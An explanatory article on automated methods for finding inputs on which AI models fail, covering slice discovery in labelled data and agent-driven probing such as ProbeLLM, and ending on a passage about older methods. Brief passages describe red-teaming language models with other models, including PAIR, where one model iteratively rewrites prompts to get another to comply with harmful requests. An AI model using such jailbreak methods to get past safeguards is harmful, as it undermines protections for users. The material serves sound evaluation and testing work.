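# Automated discovery of the inputs on which AI models fail

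## What a blind spot is and how an automated search for one works

Automated failure discovery uses software to find the kinds of input on which an AI model fails. Developers usually judge a model by its average score on a test set, which can hide a serious weakness. Researchers therefore build systems that look for such weaknesses directly, in recent years often with a language model at the core. Such a system tests the target model, checks the results, identifies what the failures have in common and proposes data to fix them.

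A model can do badly on one group of inputs even if its average accuracy is high. Suppose an image classifier is 95% accurate on 10,000 photographs, so it makes 500 errors. If 400 of the photographs show night-time scenes and the classifier gets only 40% of those right, then 240 of the errors, almost half, come from 4% of the photographs. The classifier makes the other 260 errors on the remaining 9,600 photographs, where its accuracy is about 97%.

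The weak group often has no label, so nobody can look up the model's accuracy on it. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022), which presents a method for finding such groups, gives a medical example. Models that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays have relied on the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert as treatment. These models often fail on patients who have a collapsed lung but no drain yet, for whom a missed diagnosis could be fatal. Hospital data may not record whether a drain is visible, and someone has to suspect the problem before they can measure it.

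### The basic terms

The *target model* is the model or agent whose weaknesses are being sought, and the *discovery agent* is the automated system that does the seeking. A *probe* is one test: a question, an image with a question, or a task in a working environment such as a computer terminal. Each probe has a *reference answer*, the answer or solution that it treats as correct. A *verifier*, which may be a program, a model or a person, decides whether the target's output is correct. If the verifier rejects the output, that probe is a *failure case*. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, a system that searches for failures of language models, write this as an indicator. With f(x) for the target's output on probe x, r(x) for the reference answer, and V for a verifier that returns 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one:

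fail(x) = 1 if V(f(x), r(x)) = 0, and fail(x) = 0 otherwise.

The indicator depends on the verifier and the reference answer as much as on the target. If the reference answer is wrong, a correct output counts as a failure.

A *slice* is a group of inputs that share a describable property, such as night-time photographs. Eyuboglu and colleagues count a slice as weak when

accuracy inside the slice < accuracy outside the slice − ε,

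where ε is a margin that depends on the application. They set it at ten percentage points in their own experiments. The night-time slice passes easily, with 40% inside against 97.3% outside. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) uses a slightly different yardstick and compares the slice with the whole population, the slice included. For a slice that holds a share p of all inputs, the gap to the whole is (1 − p) times the gap to the rest. At 4% the choice hardly matters (55 points against 57.3), but for a slice that holds half of all inputs it halves the gap. The requirement of a describable property matters more. Without it the definition would be empty, because anyone can collect all of a model's errors into one group and report an accuracy of zero.

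A *failure mode* is an error that recurs across inputs through the same mechanism. It describes how the model fails, whereas a slice describes which inputs it fails on. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma et al., 2026), a system that diagnoses AI agents, gives the example of an agent that computes a total and stops without saving the required report. The same agent might also fail to save a file after analysing a spreadsheet, and another after querying a database. Those two tasks belong to different slices because their subjects differ, but the error is the same. If an agent instead tries to save the file and hits a write error, the file is still missing, but the agent needs a different repair. Sorting failures by topic or outcome would therefore group together errors that developers have to fix separately.

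A *blind spot* is a slice or failure mode on which the model does clearly worse than elsewhere and which its developers do not know about. Once someone has documented the weakness, it is no longer a blind spot, even if the model has not improved.

### One pass through the loop

*VisionPsy-Nano* (Hashmi, Zolfaghari and colleagues, 2026) applies most of the process to a model that answers questions about images and is small enough to run on a phone. Its discovery agent was Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model of the same general type.

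Each round began with 21 images, drawn more often from the data sources on which the target had been failing. For each image, the agent received a known question and answer and a running catalogue of suspected weaknesses, and it wrote up to four probes aimed at those weaknesses. The target answered them through the same software the team used for its benchmark tests. The agent then graded each answer as pass, partial or fail with the image in view, and gave a severity and a short reason. At the end of the round, it read the 40 most recent failures and rewrote the catalogue for the next round, merging some entries and adding others.

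The team had started the catalogue with 13 suspected weaknesses. Over 300 rounds, the agent rewrote all 13 and added 24 more, including misread stem-and-leaf plots, header rows mistaken for data, and gibberish in reply to simple arithmetic. All 24 had appeared by round 51, and more than 10,000 further graded probes produced no new entry. The target may have had no other notable weaknesses in those images, or the agent may have run out of ideas. This run alone is not enough to tell which.

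A catalogue entry is still a hypothesis that needs testing on new cases, which ProbeAgent does in a separate stage. For example, when an agent fails to save its report, the system builds new tasks that still require a file but change the subject, the data or the format, and runs the same agent on them. If the agent keeps failing to save the file, the explanation gains support, but if the failure never recurs, it probably came from something in the original task. Hashmi and colleagues also kept testing the weaknesses in their catalogue, but their check is weaker because the model that wrote each entry also wrote the probes for it and graded the answers.

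To repair the weaknesses, Hashmi and colleagues grouped them into six areas, assembled training examples for each, trained six specialist copies of the model and merged them into one. The merged model averaged 62.3 over 17 benchmarks, 7.4 points above the original model. Part of that gain came from broad training before the search began. In a narrower, more informative comparison, training on data aimed at the diagnosed failures produced better results than training on the same amount of generic data in all four capability areas the team measured.

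Retraining changes the model, so the diagnosis goes out of date and the loop has to start again. *APT* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) automates this loop for text-to-image models. In every round, it tests the current model on 120 prompts with checklists, writes new training prompts that mostly target the weak capabilities, retrains the model and tests it again. The same model, GPT-4.1-mini, marks the checklists in both testing and training, so training would reward any error it makes consistently, and the next test would miss it.

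### What the agent adds

A fixed script could carry out several of these steps. The process becomes agent-driven when each choice depends on earlier results and the system can construct the test it needs next. Methods that look for slices in an existing test set cannot construct new tests. *FailureAtlas* (2025) notes that they therefore depend on test sets that cover some kinds of input much better than others and make it hard to isolate the factor behind a failure. If every night-time photograph in the set is also blurred, no analysis of the set can show whether darkness or blur caused the failures. An agent with an image editor can darken a sharp photograph and test the model on it.

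*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) describes an agent that works this way. It writes Python scripts that query the target, generate new images and edit existing ones, for example to change the colour of a suit, and it reads the target's scores before choosing the next experiment. In one run, the agent first concluded that a teddy bear detector gave higher scores to bears in educational settings. It then tested this by generating images of bears in such settings and elsewhere. The scores did not match its prediction. The highest went to images of a child interacting with the bear, so the agent revised its hypothesis. Most runs settled within two to four such rounds.

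Li and colleagues also tried the agent on released models and found that YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. This dependence predicts that pedestrians who are nowhere near a crosswalk are a weak slice, but not how many pedestrians the detector would miss on real roads.

The agent can also adapt during its own training. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL* (2026), a questioner learns by reinforcement from the target's answers, and its questions move towards finer visual detail and combinations of skills as training goes on.

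### Where the idea came from

Early work used people to find blind spots. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) distinguished "known unknowns", cases on which a model is unsure, from "unknown unknowns", cases on which it is confident and wrong. The usual practice of checking unsure cases finds only known unknowns, and random checking takes many checks when the important cases are rare. In the paper's example, fewer than one web page in a thousand contains hate speech. A classifier with a 5% error rate would then miss about one hateful page in every 20,000 pages, and a reviewer checking at random would see around 1,000 false alarms before finding it.

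Researchers paid online workers to submit pages that the classifier would get wrong, with a bonus of up to 50 cents that rose with the classifier's confidence in its mistake. For hate speech, 27% of the submitted pages exposed an error, compared with 9% in a conventional sample spread across confidence levels. For adult content, the figures were just over 25% and 16%. A new model could learn to distinguish the two kinds of error in the submitted pages, which suggests that the errors reflected systematic gaps rather than isolated oddities. An earlier version of the scheme paid for any error, and workers sent in harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because those were easier to find than the hateful pages it had missed. Automated searches that use a crude measure of success also risk favoring the errors that are easiest to find.

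In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) used an algorithm to choose which inputs to check. In their example, a classifier trained only on black dogs and on white and brown cats labels a white dog a cat with high confidence. Such errors cluster because the gap in the training data affects all white dogs alike. The algorithm therefore groups similar inputs and divides a limited number of human labels between groups that have already yielded errors and groups it has barely tried. The researchers note that if the available features do not distinguish the failing inputs from the others, no method can do better than a blind search.

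From about 2021, researchers in a second line of work, slice discovery, searched labelled data for groups of inputs on which a model performs poorly, without specifying the groups in advance. Neural networks tend to give similar inputs similar internal representations, so *The Spotlight* (d'Eon et al., 2021) searched the space of these representations for regions with many errors. In a model that rates product reviews as positive or negative, it found a group of reviews in Spanish. The model had been trained only on English sentences and consistently rated the Spanish reviews negative.

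Later searches used language models to write the tests. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) set out the basic method, in which one model writes test cases, the target model responds, and a classifier picks out the harmful responses. In *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023) used a language model to describe the failures too. They collected pairs of sentences that differ in meaning but that CLIP, a component of many image generators, encodes almost identically. GPT-4 identified 14 patterns in these pairs, such as ignored negation, and wrote new pairs to match. Without the collected pairs, language models came up with only two of the 14, so most of the findings came from the pairs rather than from the models' prior knowledge of CLIP.

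### What a reported blind spot has to establish

An apparent failure may be a correct output scored against a wrong label. When d'Eon and colleagues looked at the individual reviews on which a sentiment model's error was largest, they found that almost all of the labels were wrong. One review called a CD a waste of money, but the data recorded four or five stars. A search that just collects the largest errors will therefore pick up many mislabeled examples.

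People may describe a blind spot incorrectly. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 people groups of images, most of them chosen by slice discovery algorithms, and asked them to describe where an object detector was failing. The researchers then gathered more images that fitted each description. Only 51% of the descriptions they could test were correct, meaning that accuracy was at least 20 points lower on the matching images. Descriptions that fitted most of the images shown were no more reliable than the others. A company that wrongly concludes that its detector misses stop signs in snow may waste money by sending out cars to photograph snow or holding back its product in cold regions.

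The search cannot measure how common a blind spot is, because it looks for failures. Of the graded probes in the run by Hashmi and colleagues, 78.3% ended in a fail or a partial, and the team notes that uniform sampling from the same images would have produced a very different result. Estimating frequency requires a sample of ordinary inputs. The estimate can completely change the priority of a repair. If night-time scenes made up one photograph in a thousand instead of one in twenty-five, the same 40% accuracy on them would add 0.06 of a percentage point to the classifier's overall error rate instead of 2.4, and the case for collecting more of them would depend on how much harm each error does.

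## Finding weak groups of inputs in labelled data

In the simplest version of the problem, the target model has already answered a full test set with reference answers, so developers can look for the groups of inputs it handles badly without any new probes. The search is easiest when the data are in a table, because the columns already divide the inputs into groups.

### Searching a table

In a table, a slice is a combination of column values, such as "sex = male and education = doctorate". Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) present Slice Finder, a search tool, in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*. One of their examples is a model that uses census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They measure its errors by log loss, which is zero for a perfect model and 0.69 for one that always predicts a 50% chance.

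| Group | People | Log loss | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 30,000 | 0.35 | – |
| Men | 20,000 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Women | 10,000 | 0.22 | −0.29 |
| Professional specialty | 4,000 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Doctorate | 400 | 0.56 | 0.33 |

The effect size compares the average loss L in a slice with the average loss among everyone else, relative to the variance σ² of individual losses:

effect size = √2 × (L_slice − L_rest) / √(σ²_slice + σ²_rest)

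People in professional occupations have a higher loss than men but a smaller effect size, because effect size compares each group with everyone outside it. Their loss is 0.45, against about 0.33 for everyone else, while the loss for men is 0.41, against 0.22. Doctorate holders have the largest effect size, and the model does little better than even odds on them, but they number only 400. Slice Finder lets the user set a minimum effect size. It ranks the slices that meet this minimum by number of conditions, fewest first, and then by size, largest first.

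Checking every combination of column values soon becomes impractical. A slice can fix each column to one of its values or leave it unrestricted, so ten columns with five values each give 6¹⁰ − 1 slices, about 60 million. Allowing at most three conditions per slice cuts this to 16,175. *AutoSlicer* (2022) also limits the number of conditions and sets a minimum slice size, partly because people find long combinations hard to interpret.

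The search can also skip every slice inside one that is too small to matter, because an extra condition can remove rows from a slice but never add them. An extra condition cannot increase the number of errors either, but it can raise or lower the error rate. A slice with an ordinary error rate may contain a smaller one on which the model nearly always fails, so the search cannot discard a slice just because its error rate looks normal.

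Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, get around this with a score that rewards errors and penalises small size:

score = α × (error rate in slice / overall error rate − 1) − (1 − α) × (n / |S| − 1)

Here n is the number of rows in the data, |S| is the number in the slice, and α sets the importance of errors relative to size. The night-time photographs from the earlier example make up 400 of 10,000 images and have an error rate of 60%, against 5% overall, so the first bracket is 11 and the second is 24. The slice scores 9.25 with α at 0.95, the usual setting in the SliceLine experiments, but −6.5 with α at 0.5. SliceLine reports only slices with positive scores, so the user's choice of α determines whether this slice is a top result or missing from the list.

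The score also makes pruning possible. Suppose another group of 300 photographs contains only six errors. No part of it can have more than 300 photographs or six errors, so with α at 0.95 and a minimum size of 100, no part can score above about −2.2. SliceLine therefore skips that branch without looking at the data again. It also skips branches that cannot beat the best slices found so far. Neither kind of pruning removes a true top scorer.

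SliceLine searched 192 million rows of advertising data from the company Criteo. The data had 75.6 million column values, but only 209 of them occurred in enough rows to meet the minimum group size. SliceLine built combinations of up to six conditions from those 209, with about 13,000 candidates at the last level, in under 45 minutes on a small cluster. Sagadeeva and Boehm usually set the minimum size at 1% of the rows, which in data of this size would exclude any group smaller than 1.9 million rows.

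Slice Finder also saves time by not searching inside a slice it has already reported. This keeps the findings broad and readable, but Sagadeeva and Boehm object that it can miss the slices with the largest errors. For example, if the tool reports men as a weak group, it never checks men with doctorates. Any search over thousands of groups will also turn up some that look weak by chance, so Slice Finder includes a statistical correction.

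### Embeddings

Photographs and free text have no columns, but metadata can sometimes take their place. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) applies SliceLine to recorded facts about pedestrians in images, such as their gender, their size and how much of them is hidden. If nobody has recorded such facts, the usual substitute is an embedding.

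An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a neural network computes from an input. Each input becomes a point in a space where similar inputs lie close together, so a weak slice should appear as a region with many errors.

The embedding can come from the target model, usually from its last layer before the output, or from a separate model. CLIP, for example, was trained on 400 million image-text pairs to embed each image near the text that describes it. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that CLIP's embeddings of photographs generally exposed weak slices better than the target's own. The advantage shrank when the target relied on a misleading cue, such as the chest drain in X-rays of collapsed lungs. A model that relies on the drain has to represent it, so its own embedding separates patients with drains from those without.

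### Domino

Eyuboglu and colleagues' method, Domino, has three steps. It first embeds every input in a space shared with text, using CLIP for photographs. CLIP is likely to represent X-rays poorly, so the team trained similar models on X-rays paired with radiologists' reports. Domino compresses very long embeddings to 128 numbers to speed up the next step.

It then sorts the inputs with a mixture model, which assumes that each input comes from one of several groups, 25 in the team's experiments. Each group has a share of the data, a position and spread in the embedding space, a mix of true labels and a mix of predictions. An algorithm alternates between estimating which group each input belongs to and re-estimating the groups, so as to maximise

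ℓ = Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

where zᵢ is the embedding of input i, yᵢ its true label, ŷᵢ the target's prediction and Sⱼ group j.

The exponent γ sets how much the labels and predictions count. If it were zero, Domino would group images by appearance alone. It has to be fairly large, because one label and one prediction would otherwise have little influence beside the 128 numbers that describe appearance. Suppose the target missed a pedestrian in a photograph, and "no pedestrian" makes up 10% of the predictions in group A and 80% in group B. Suppose also that the two groups have the same mix of labels. With γ at 1, the prediction multiplies the odds that the photograph belongs to group B rather than A by eight. With γ at 10, the team's setting, it multiplies them by 8¹⁰, or about a billion, so the photograph will join group B unless its appearance fits group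 A far better. A high γ can also put unlike images together because they share a type of error, and the team advises lowering it when the groups look incoherent.

Domino picks out the weak groups by comparing each group's mix of labels with its mix of predictions and returning the groups where the two differ most. This works only if a group contains mainly one type of error. In a group with as many cats called dogs as dogs called cats, the two mixes would be identical.

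The last step is to name each group. Domino averages the embeddings in the group, subtracts the average for the group's most common class, and chooses the phrase whose embedding best matches what remains. Without the subtraction, the best phrase for a weak group of cars might be "a photo of a car". For one large set of everyday photographs, the candidates were the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia, each placed after "a photo of", so none could express "a bicycle partly hidden by a person". Domino ranked the right name first in about a third of tests with known weaknesses.

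### Spotlight and PlaneSpot

Domino divides up the whole embedding space and then picks out the bad parts. Spotlight, the earlier method by d'Eon and colleagues, looks for one bad region at a time. It gives each input a weight that is 1 at the centre μ of the region and falls to zero with distance:

kᵢ = max(1 − τ‖xᵢ − μ‖², 0)

Here xᵢ is the input's embedding, and a larger τ makes the region tighter. Spotlight adjusts μ and τ to maximise the weighted average loss, Σkᵢℓᵢ / Σkᵢ, where ℓᵢ is the target's loss on input i. The total weight must stay above a minimum, or the region could shrink to the single worst input. The search starts with a region that covers all the data and gradually tightens it. Spotlight then discounts the losses it has already covered and repeats the search.

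On a model that predicts gender from photographs of faces, the first region Spotlight found contained faces in profile, and the second contained mostly young children. Later regions contained shadowed or partly hidden faces, Black faces in poor light, and Asian faces. Spotlight was given no labels for any of these features.

Spotlight's minimum region size limits how small a weak group it can isolate. d'Eon and colleagues chose 2% of the data for images and 5% for other inputs, because much smaller regions showed no common theme and larger ones were too broad. In a set of 10,000 images, the minimum is 200, so a weak group of 20 would be only a small part of the region. Spotlight also uses only the loss, which does not distinguish a missed pedestrian from a false alarm. Domino usually separates these errors because it models labels and predictions directly.

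Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* that clustering is easier in fewer dimensions. Their method, PlaneSpot, takes one class at a time and reduces the target model's embedding of each image to two dimensions. It adds the model's confidence in the correct class as a third dimension, then clusters the images. It ranks the clusters by error rate times number of errors, so a cluster of 400 images with 240 errors scores 144, while a cluster of ten images that are all wrong scores 10.

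In tests with planted flaws, PlaneSpot was competitive with Domino and Spotlight and often better. A person can also look at the map. This helps because several known blind spots appear on such maps as small or oddly shaped patches that a standard clustering algorithm would probably miss.

All three methods can exaggerate a weakness, because they use the errors to form the groups. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a model that is 90% accurate on images of zebras with people. If a method returns only the 10% of these images that the model got wrong, the model's accuracy on "zebras with people" appears to be zero. Getting the true figure requires measuring accuracy on all the images that fit the description.

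### From naming clusters to testing proposals

The descriptions are often the weakest part of these methods. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) cites automatic descriptions such as "a photo of skiing at sandal", which give a developer nothing to act on. It attributes the problem to the embedding spaces, which mix many properties and so produce clusters with no single theme.

Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, object instead that the outside model names a cluster without reference to why the target model made those errors. They work with models that first predict named concepts, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and then derive the answer from them. CB-SLICE changes one concept at a time to find which ones affect the answer most, then groups the errors by the model's predictions for those concepts. The explanation therefore comes from the target's own computation,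 but the method works only on models with a concept layer.

HiBug2 also uses an outside model, but it describes the images before searching for weak groups. A GPT model first proposes attributes of the main object, the background and the whole image, then tags every image with a value for each attribute. HiBug2 searches the resulting table for weak combinations of values, and the values give each combination a readable name. It ignores combinations with fewer than ten images and builds longer ones only from those that remain, which makes its search 510 times faster than a naive one.

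*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does something similar for tests of language models. A language model describes the skill that each question requires. EvalTree embeds these descriptions, clusters them into a tree that runs from broad skills to narrow ones, and tests whether accuracy on each branch is clearly below a chosen threshold. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the 2024 model GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of questions about combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those that use trigonometry to analyse geometric relationships.

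EvalTree also treats broad groups differently from Slice Finder. It reports a branch only if all the larger branches below it are weak too. If a model fails at abstract algebra but does well at basic operations, EvalTree does not report "algebra" as a weakness and instead searches the branches below it.

Tags describe relationships poorly. For example, the tags "bicycle" and "occluded" do not record what is in front of the bicycle. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a system from Apple, therefore starts from hypotheses written as whole phrases. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, uses a short description of the task to list conditions that are likely to cause errors, such as "bicycle at night". A vision-language model also describes regions in a sample of images, and the language model turns recurring features into further hypotheses.

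GH-ESD then compares each hypothesis with individual objects and with the regions where the target made an error. This is more precise than judging whole images, since a street scene may contain a dozen correctly detected cars and one missed bicycle. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, receives the marked region and the question of whether the hypothesis fits. Its raw scores for the words "yes" and "no" give a match between 0 and 1:

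c = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

If the hypothesis is right, errors should become more common as the match gets stronger. GH-ESD takes the regions with a match above 0.5, sorts them, and fits a line to error against match in a sliding window. It accepts the hypothesis if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2. The hypothesis that object detectors make more errors on dumpsters that look like trucks passed this test. The one about very distant cars failed because the errors followed no consistent trend, and there were too few examples of cars hidden by trees to decide that case.

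The test is easy to pass because one steep window is enough. It could also miss a serious weakness, because a detector that failed equally often on everything that matched would show no slope. The test did modestly better than a simple cut-off on the error rate, improving F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, by 3.7% on average.

To evaluate the whole system, Zhang and colleagues collected the errors of several vision models on about 12,000 images. Three researchers defined 21 weaknesses in object detection, and annotators matched individual errors to them. Of the system's ten strongest matches for each weakness, 73% were correct, compared with 63% for HiBug2 and 28% for an adapted clustering method.

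GH-ESD also gave developers far less to read than HiBug2, producing 102 hypotheses compared with 3,666 tag combinations. About 74% of the hypotheses matched a real weakness, and together they covered 90% of the real weaknesses, compared with 36% and 71% for HiBug2. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the matches, and it had also helped write the hypotheses.

Most of the success came from the language model's general knowledge. Hypotheses based on that knowledge alone scored 62% on the ten-match test, those based on the data alone scored 21%, and both together scored 73%. Tong and colleagues had found the opposite with CLIP, where language models produced few of the failure patterns unless they were given data. This is probably because hidden objects and bad light are familiar problems in object detection, while much less was known about CLIP's failures. The benchmark may also favour familiar problems,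 since experts chose the weaknesses and the team replaced all the detectors' other errors with correct answers.

Zhang and colleagues also used one finding, that detectors struggle with bicycles partly hidden by a person, to improve a detector. They retrained it with more weight on images that matched this description, and its average precision on bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6. Further training on all bicycle images gave an average precision of only 28.6, although the two runs also differed in training method.

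### Asking a person about selected examples

Sometimes developers have a few errors that seem related and want to find the rest. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-5 answered that Montreal is further north than London and that Paris is south of Ulaanbaatar. Both answers are wrong, perhaps because the model associates cold places with the north. In active slice discovery, an algorithm picks further examples, a person says whether each one belongs to the same group, or slice, and a classifier learns from the replies.

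The team tried this on the Jigsaw dataset of comments labelled for toxicity. The slices were human-defined categories of comment, some based on identity, such as "female" and "christian", and others on reactions, such as "disagree" and "sad". The classifier used either embeddings from the language model Llama-3.1-8B or the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts an embedding into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once.

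The best algorithms picked the comments on which the classifier was least certain for labelling. They did better than random choice and algorithms designed to pick a varied sample. The team tested three measures of uncertainty, called least confidence, prediction entropy and breaking ties. For a yes-or-no question, all three pick the comment whose estimated chance of belonging to the class is closest to one half.

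On several slices, the team reached competitive accuracy with 2–10% of the membership labels. The 2% figure comes from the "disagree" slice, where a small neural network reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 of 12,504 labels. A support vector machine, which is a simpler classifier, reached 83.0% with 1,000 labels using the autoencoder features, but needed 3,500 labels (about 28%) to reach 81.0% using ordinary embeddings. With the support vector machine, a few hundred labels were enough for identity slices, which often share vocabulary, while "disagree" and "sad" hardly improved with fewer than 1,000.

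These savings are probably overstated. The team reports the best accuracy on the test data and the number of labels that produced it, but in practice a developer would not know when to stop labelling. Accuracy can also be misleadingly high when a slice is small. If a fifth of the comments belonged to the slice, a classifier that always answered "no" would be 80% accurate. And because people had defined the slices beforehand, the experiment shows how few labels a developer needs to find the other members of a suspected slice, which is easier than discovering one that nobody suspects.

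### Weaknesses that the data do not contain

Methods that only sort existing data cannot find a weakness on inputs that the data do not include, and weaknesses on very rare inputs are almost as hard to find. If one road photograph in 5,000 shows a flood, a test set of 10,000 will contain about two flood photographs. HiBug2 requires ten images and SliceLine requires at least 32 rows by default, so neither would report floods as a weakness even if the target failed on both photographs.

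A language model can propose "flooded road" without an example from the data, but GH-ESD would have too few images to test the idea. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset's coverage limits their method. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that a tool like Domino can give developers a false sense of security, and recommend also running standard evaluations on representative, accurately labelled test sets.

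HiBug2 also predicts weak slices beyond the test set, partly by replacing tags in the combinations it has found. Chen and colleagues report that image classifiers performed up to 64.6% worse on the predicted slices. Developers have to find or generate new images to check these predictions.

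## Choosing the next question to ask the model

An agent that writes its own tests can go beyond the images or questions in an existing set, but it has to decide what to ask. A model has to write each question, the target has to answer it and a verifier has to check the answer, so asking everything would take too much time and money. Song, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, worked with a copy of English Wikipedia with 28.8 million paragraphs. They asked 25 questions about each paragraph they tested, so testing every paragraph would have taken 720 million questions.

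An agent with a limited number of questions has to divide them between new areas and areas where the target model has already failed. Suppose it can ask 100 questions, and the target gets an early one about leap years wrong. If the agent asks 99 more about leap years, it will learn a lot about that weakness but nothing about any other. But if it asks each of them about a different subject, it won't be able to tell whether an error is a recurring weakness or a one-off slip.

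Huang and colleagues, who built ProbeLLM, express this goal as a sum. If a search finds K failure modes, with nₖ failures of mode k, its value is

U = Σₖ min(nₖ, m)

where m caps the credit for any one mode. With m at 5, twenty failures of a single mode are worth 5, while five failures of each of four modes are worth 20. An agent cannot maximise this sum directly, because it does not know the modes until the search is over. ProbeLLM follows a fixed rule for dividing its questions instead.

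A language model could also choose the next question unaided, but it might choose badly. In one task in *Failing to Explore* (2026), models had a limited number of queries to find the highest point of an unknown function. They often settled on a local peak early and spent most of their remaining queries around it. Simple programs that mix exploration with exploitation beat the models on every task in the paper. None of these tasks was a search for model failures, but an agent with the same habit would keep asking about the first kind of failure it found, such as errors about leap years.

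### ProbeLLM's two search trees

ProbeLLM organises its questions in two trees, a Macro tree for finding new areas of failure and a Micro tree for exploring areas already found. It starts by asking the target model questions from an existing benchmark until it has collected a set number of failures. Each failure becomes a starting node in both trees.

Every node is a question that the target has already answered, stored as a tuple of four items:

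(x, y*(x), y(x), fail(x))

These are the question, the reference answer, the target's answer and the failure indicator, which is 1 if the verifier rejected the answer. Each node u also has two counters. N(u) is the number of visits, meaning new questions that the system has generated from that node or from nodes below it. E(u) is the number of those questions that the target failed. Their ratio estimates how likely the next question from that part of the tree is to expose a failure:

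p̂(u) = E(u) / max(1, N(u))

In each round, ProbeLLM picks one of the two trees and walks down it, choosing one child at each level, until it reaches a node that can take another child. A language model, GPT-5.2 in the main experiments, then writes a new question from that node. In the Macro tree, the model receives a representative question from each cluster of questions asked so far and has to write one on a different topic. In the Micro tree, it changes details of the node's question, such as a name or an attribute, but keeps the same topic. The model can search the web and run Python code to work out the reference answer.

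The target answers the new question and the verifier checks the answer. ProbeLLM then adds 1 to N for every node on the path it took, including the root. If the target failed, it also adds 1 to E for each of those nodes. The next round starts from the updated counts.

The reason to use the Micro tree is that failures tend to cluster. If close variants of a failed question each have a 30% chance of failing too, five independent variants have an 83% chance of exposing at least one more failure. The variants also help show whether the original error was a slip, which five questions on unrelated topics would not.

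### The selection rule

At every fork, ProbeLLM gives each child a score called an upper confidence bound, or UCB, and follows the highest. For a parent u and a child v, the score is

UCB(v | u) = p̂(v) + β √( ln(max(1, N(u))) / max(1, N(v)) )

The first term is the child's failure rate so far. The second is a bonus that shrinks as the child gets more visits, and the exploration weight β sets its size. The same rule applies to the choice between the Macro and Micro trees.

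Take β = 0.5 and a parent with 12 visits. One child has produced 6 failures in 10 visits, and another has produced 1 in 2:

- 6 in 10: 0.6 + 0.5 × √(ln 12 / 10) ≈ 0.85
- 1 in 2: 0.5 + 0.5 × √(ln 12 / 2) ≈ 1.06

ProbeLLM picks the child with two visits, even though its failure rate is lower, because two visits are too few to estimate that rate well. If the new question exposes no failure, the child's failure rate falls to 1 in 3 and its score to about 0.80, and ProbeLLM visits the well-tested child next. If the question does expose a failure, the rate rises to 2 in 3 and the score to about 1.13, and ProbeLLM visits the same child again. With β below about 0.16, ProbeLLM would have picked the well-tested child from the start.

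As written, the formula gives new nodes less priority than standard UCB, which tries every option once before comparing them. It treats a child with no visits as having one visit and no failures, so the child would score only 0.79 here.

The rule also counts a failure even if it repeats an earlier one, so it does not apply the cap m from the stated goal. If the target fails every question about leap years, that branch keeps a failure rate of 1 and the search keeps adding questions to it. To spread the search, ProbeLLM relies on the limit on children per node and on the instruction to change topic in the Macro tree.

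Huang and colleagues offer a proof that the rule approaches the best possible rate of finding failures as the number of probes grows. It rests on a known bound for UCB. Over n rounds, a branch whose failure rate is Δ below the best one receives on average at most

8 ln n / Δ² + 1 + π²/3

visits. With 100 rounds and a gap of 20 percentage points, this comes to about 925 visits, nine times the whole budget, so at that scale the bound rules nothing out. The case for the rule has to come from experiments. In these, failure rates rose with the depth of the search on four of the five benchmarks, but Huang and colleagues report no run in which ProbeLLM picked its nodes at random, so the contribution of UCB itself remains unknown.

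### What ProbeLLM found

The team tested 12 models, ranging from small open-weight models such as Llama-3.1-8B to proprietary ones such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The starting questions came from five benchmarks: MMLU (academic subjects), SuperGLUE (language understanding), MBPP (short Python programs), HellaSwag (common sense) and TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions). The team asked each model 100 new questions per benchmark, 500 in all. The lowest error rate was 31%, for GPT-oss-20b on questions derived from SuperGLUE, and the highest was 90%, for Llama-3.1-8B on questions derived from MBPP.

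When GPT-5.2 wrote the questions, a probe cost at most about 10 cents on average, including the checks. A full run of 500 probes therefore cost less than $50, and each failure found cost roughly 10 to 30 cents.

Huang and colleagues also compared ProbeLLM with two older methods. *AutoDetect* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2024) divides the work among three language models. An examiner breaks a task such as Python programming into topics. A questioner writes five questions on each topic, then keeps writing new ones, guided by those the target answered worst. An assessor reads the poor answers and suggests further topics for the examiner to add. The questioner does roughly what ProbeLLM's Micro tree does, and the examiner and assessor do roughly what its Macro tree does, but AutoDetect has no formula that shifts questions between topics as results come in. In the original experiments, GPT-3.5 Turbo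 failed 36% of AutoDetect's questions and Claude 3 Sonnet failed 31%.

The other method, PAIR, comes from safety testing. One model repeatedly rewrites a prompt to get another to comply with a harmful request.

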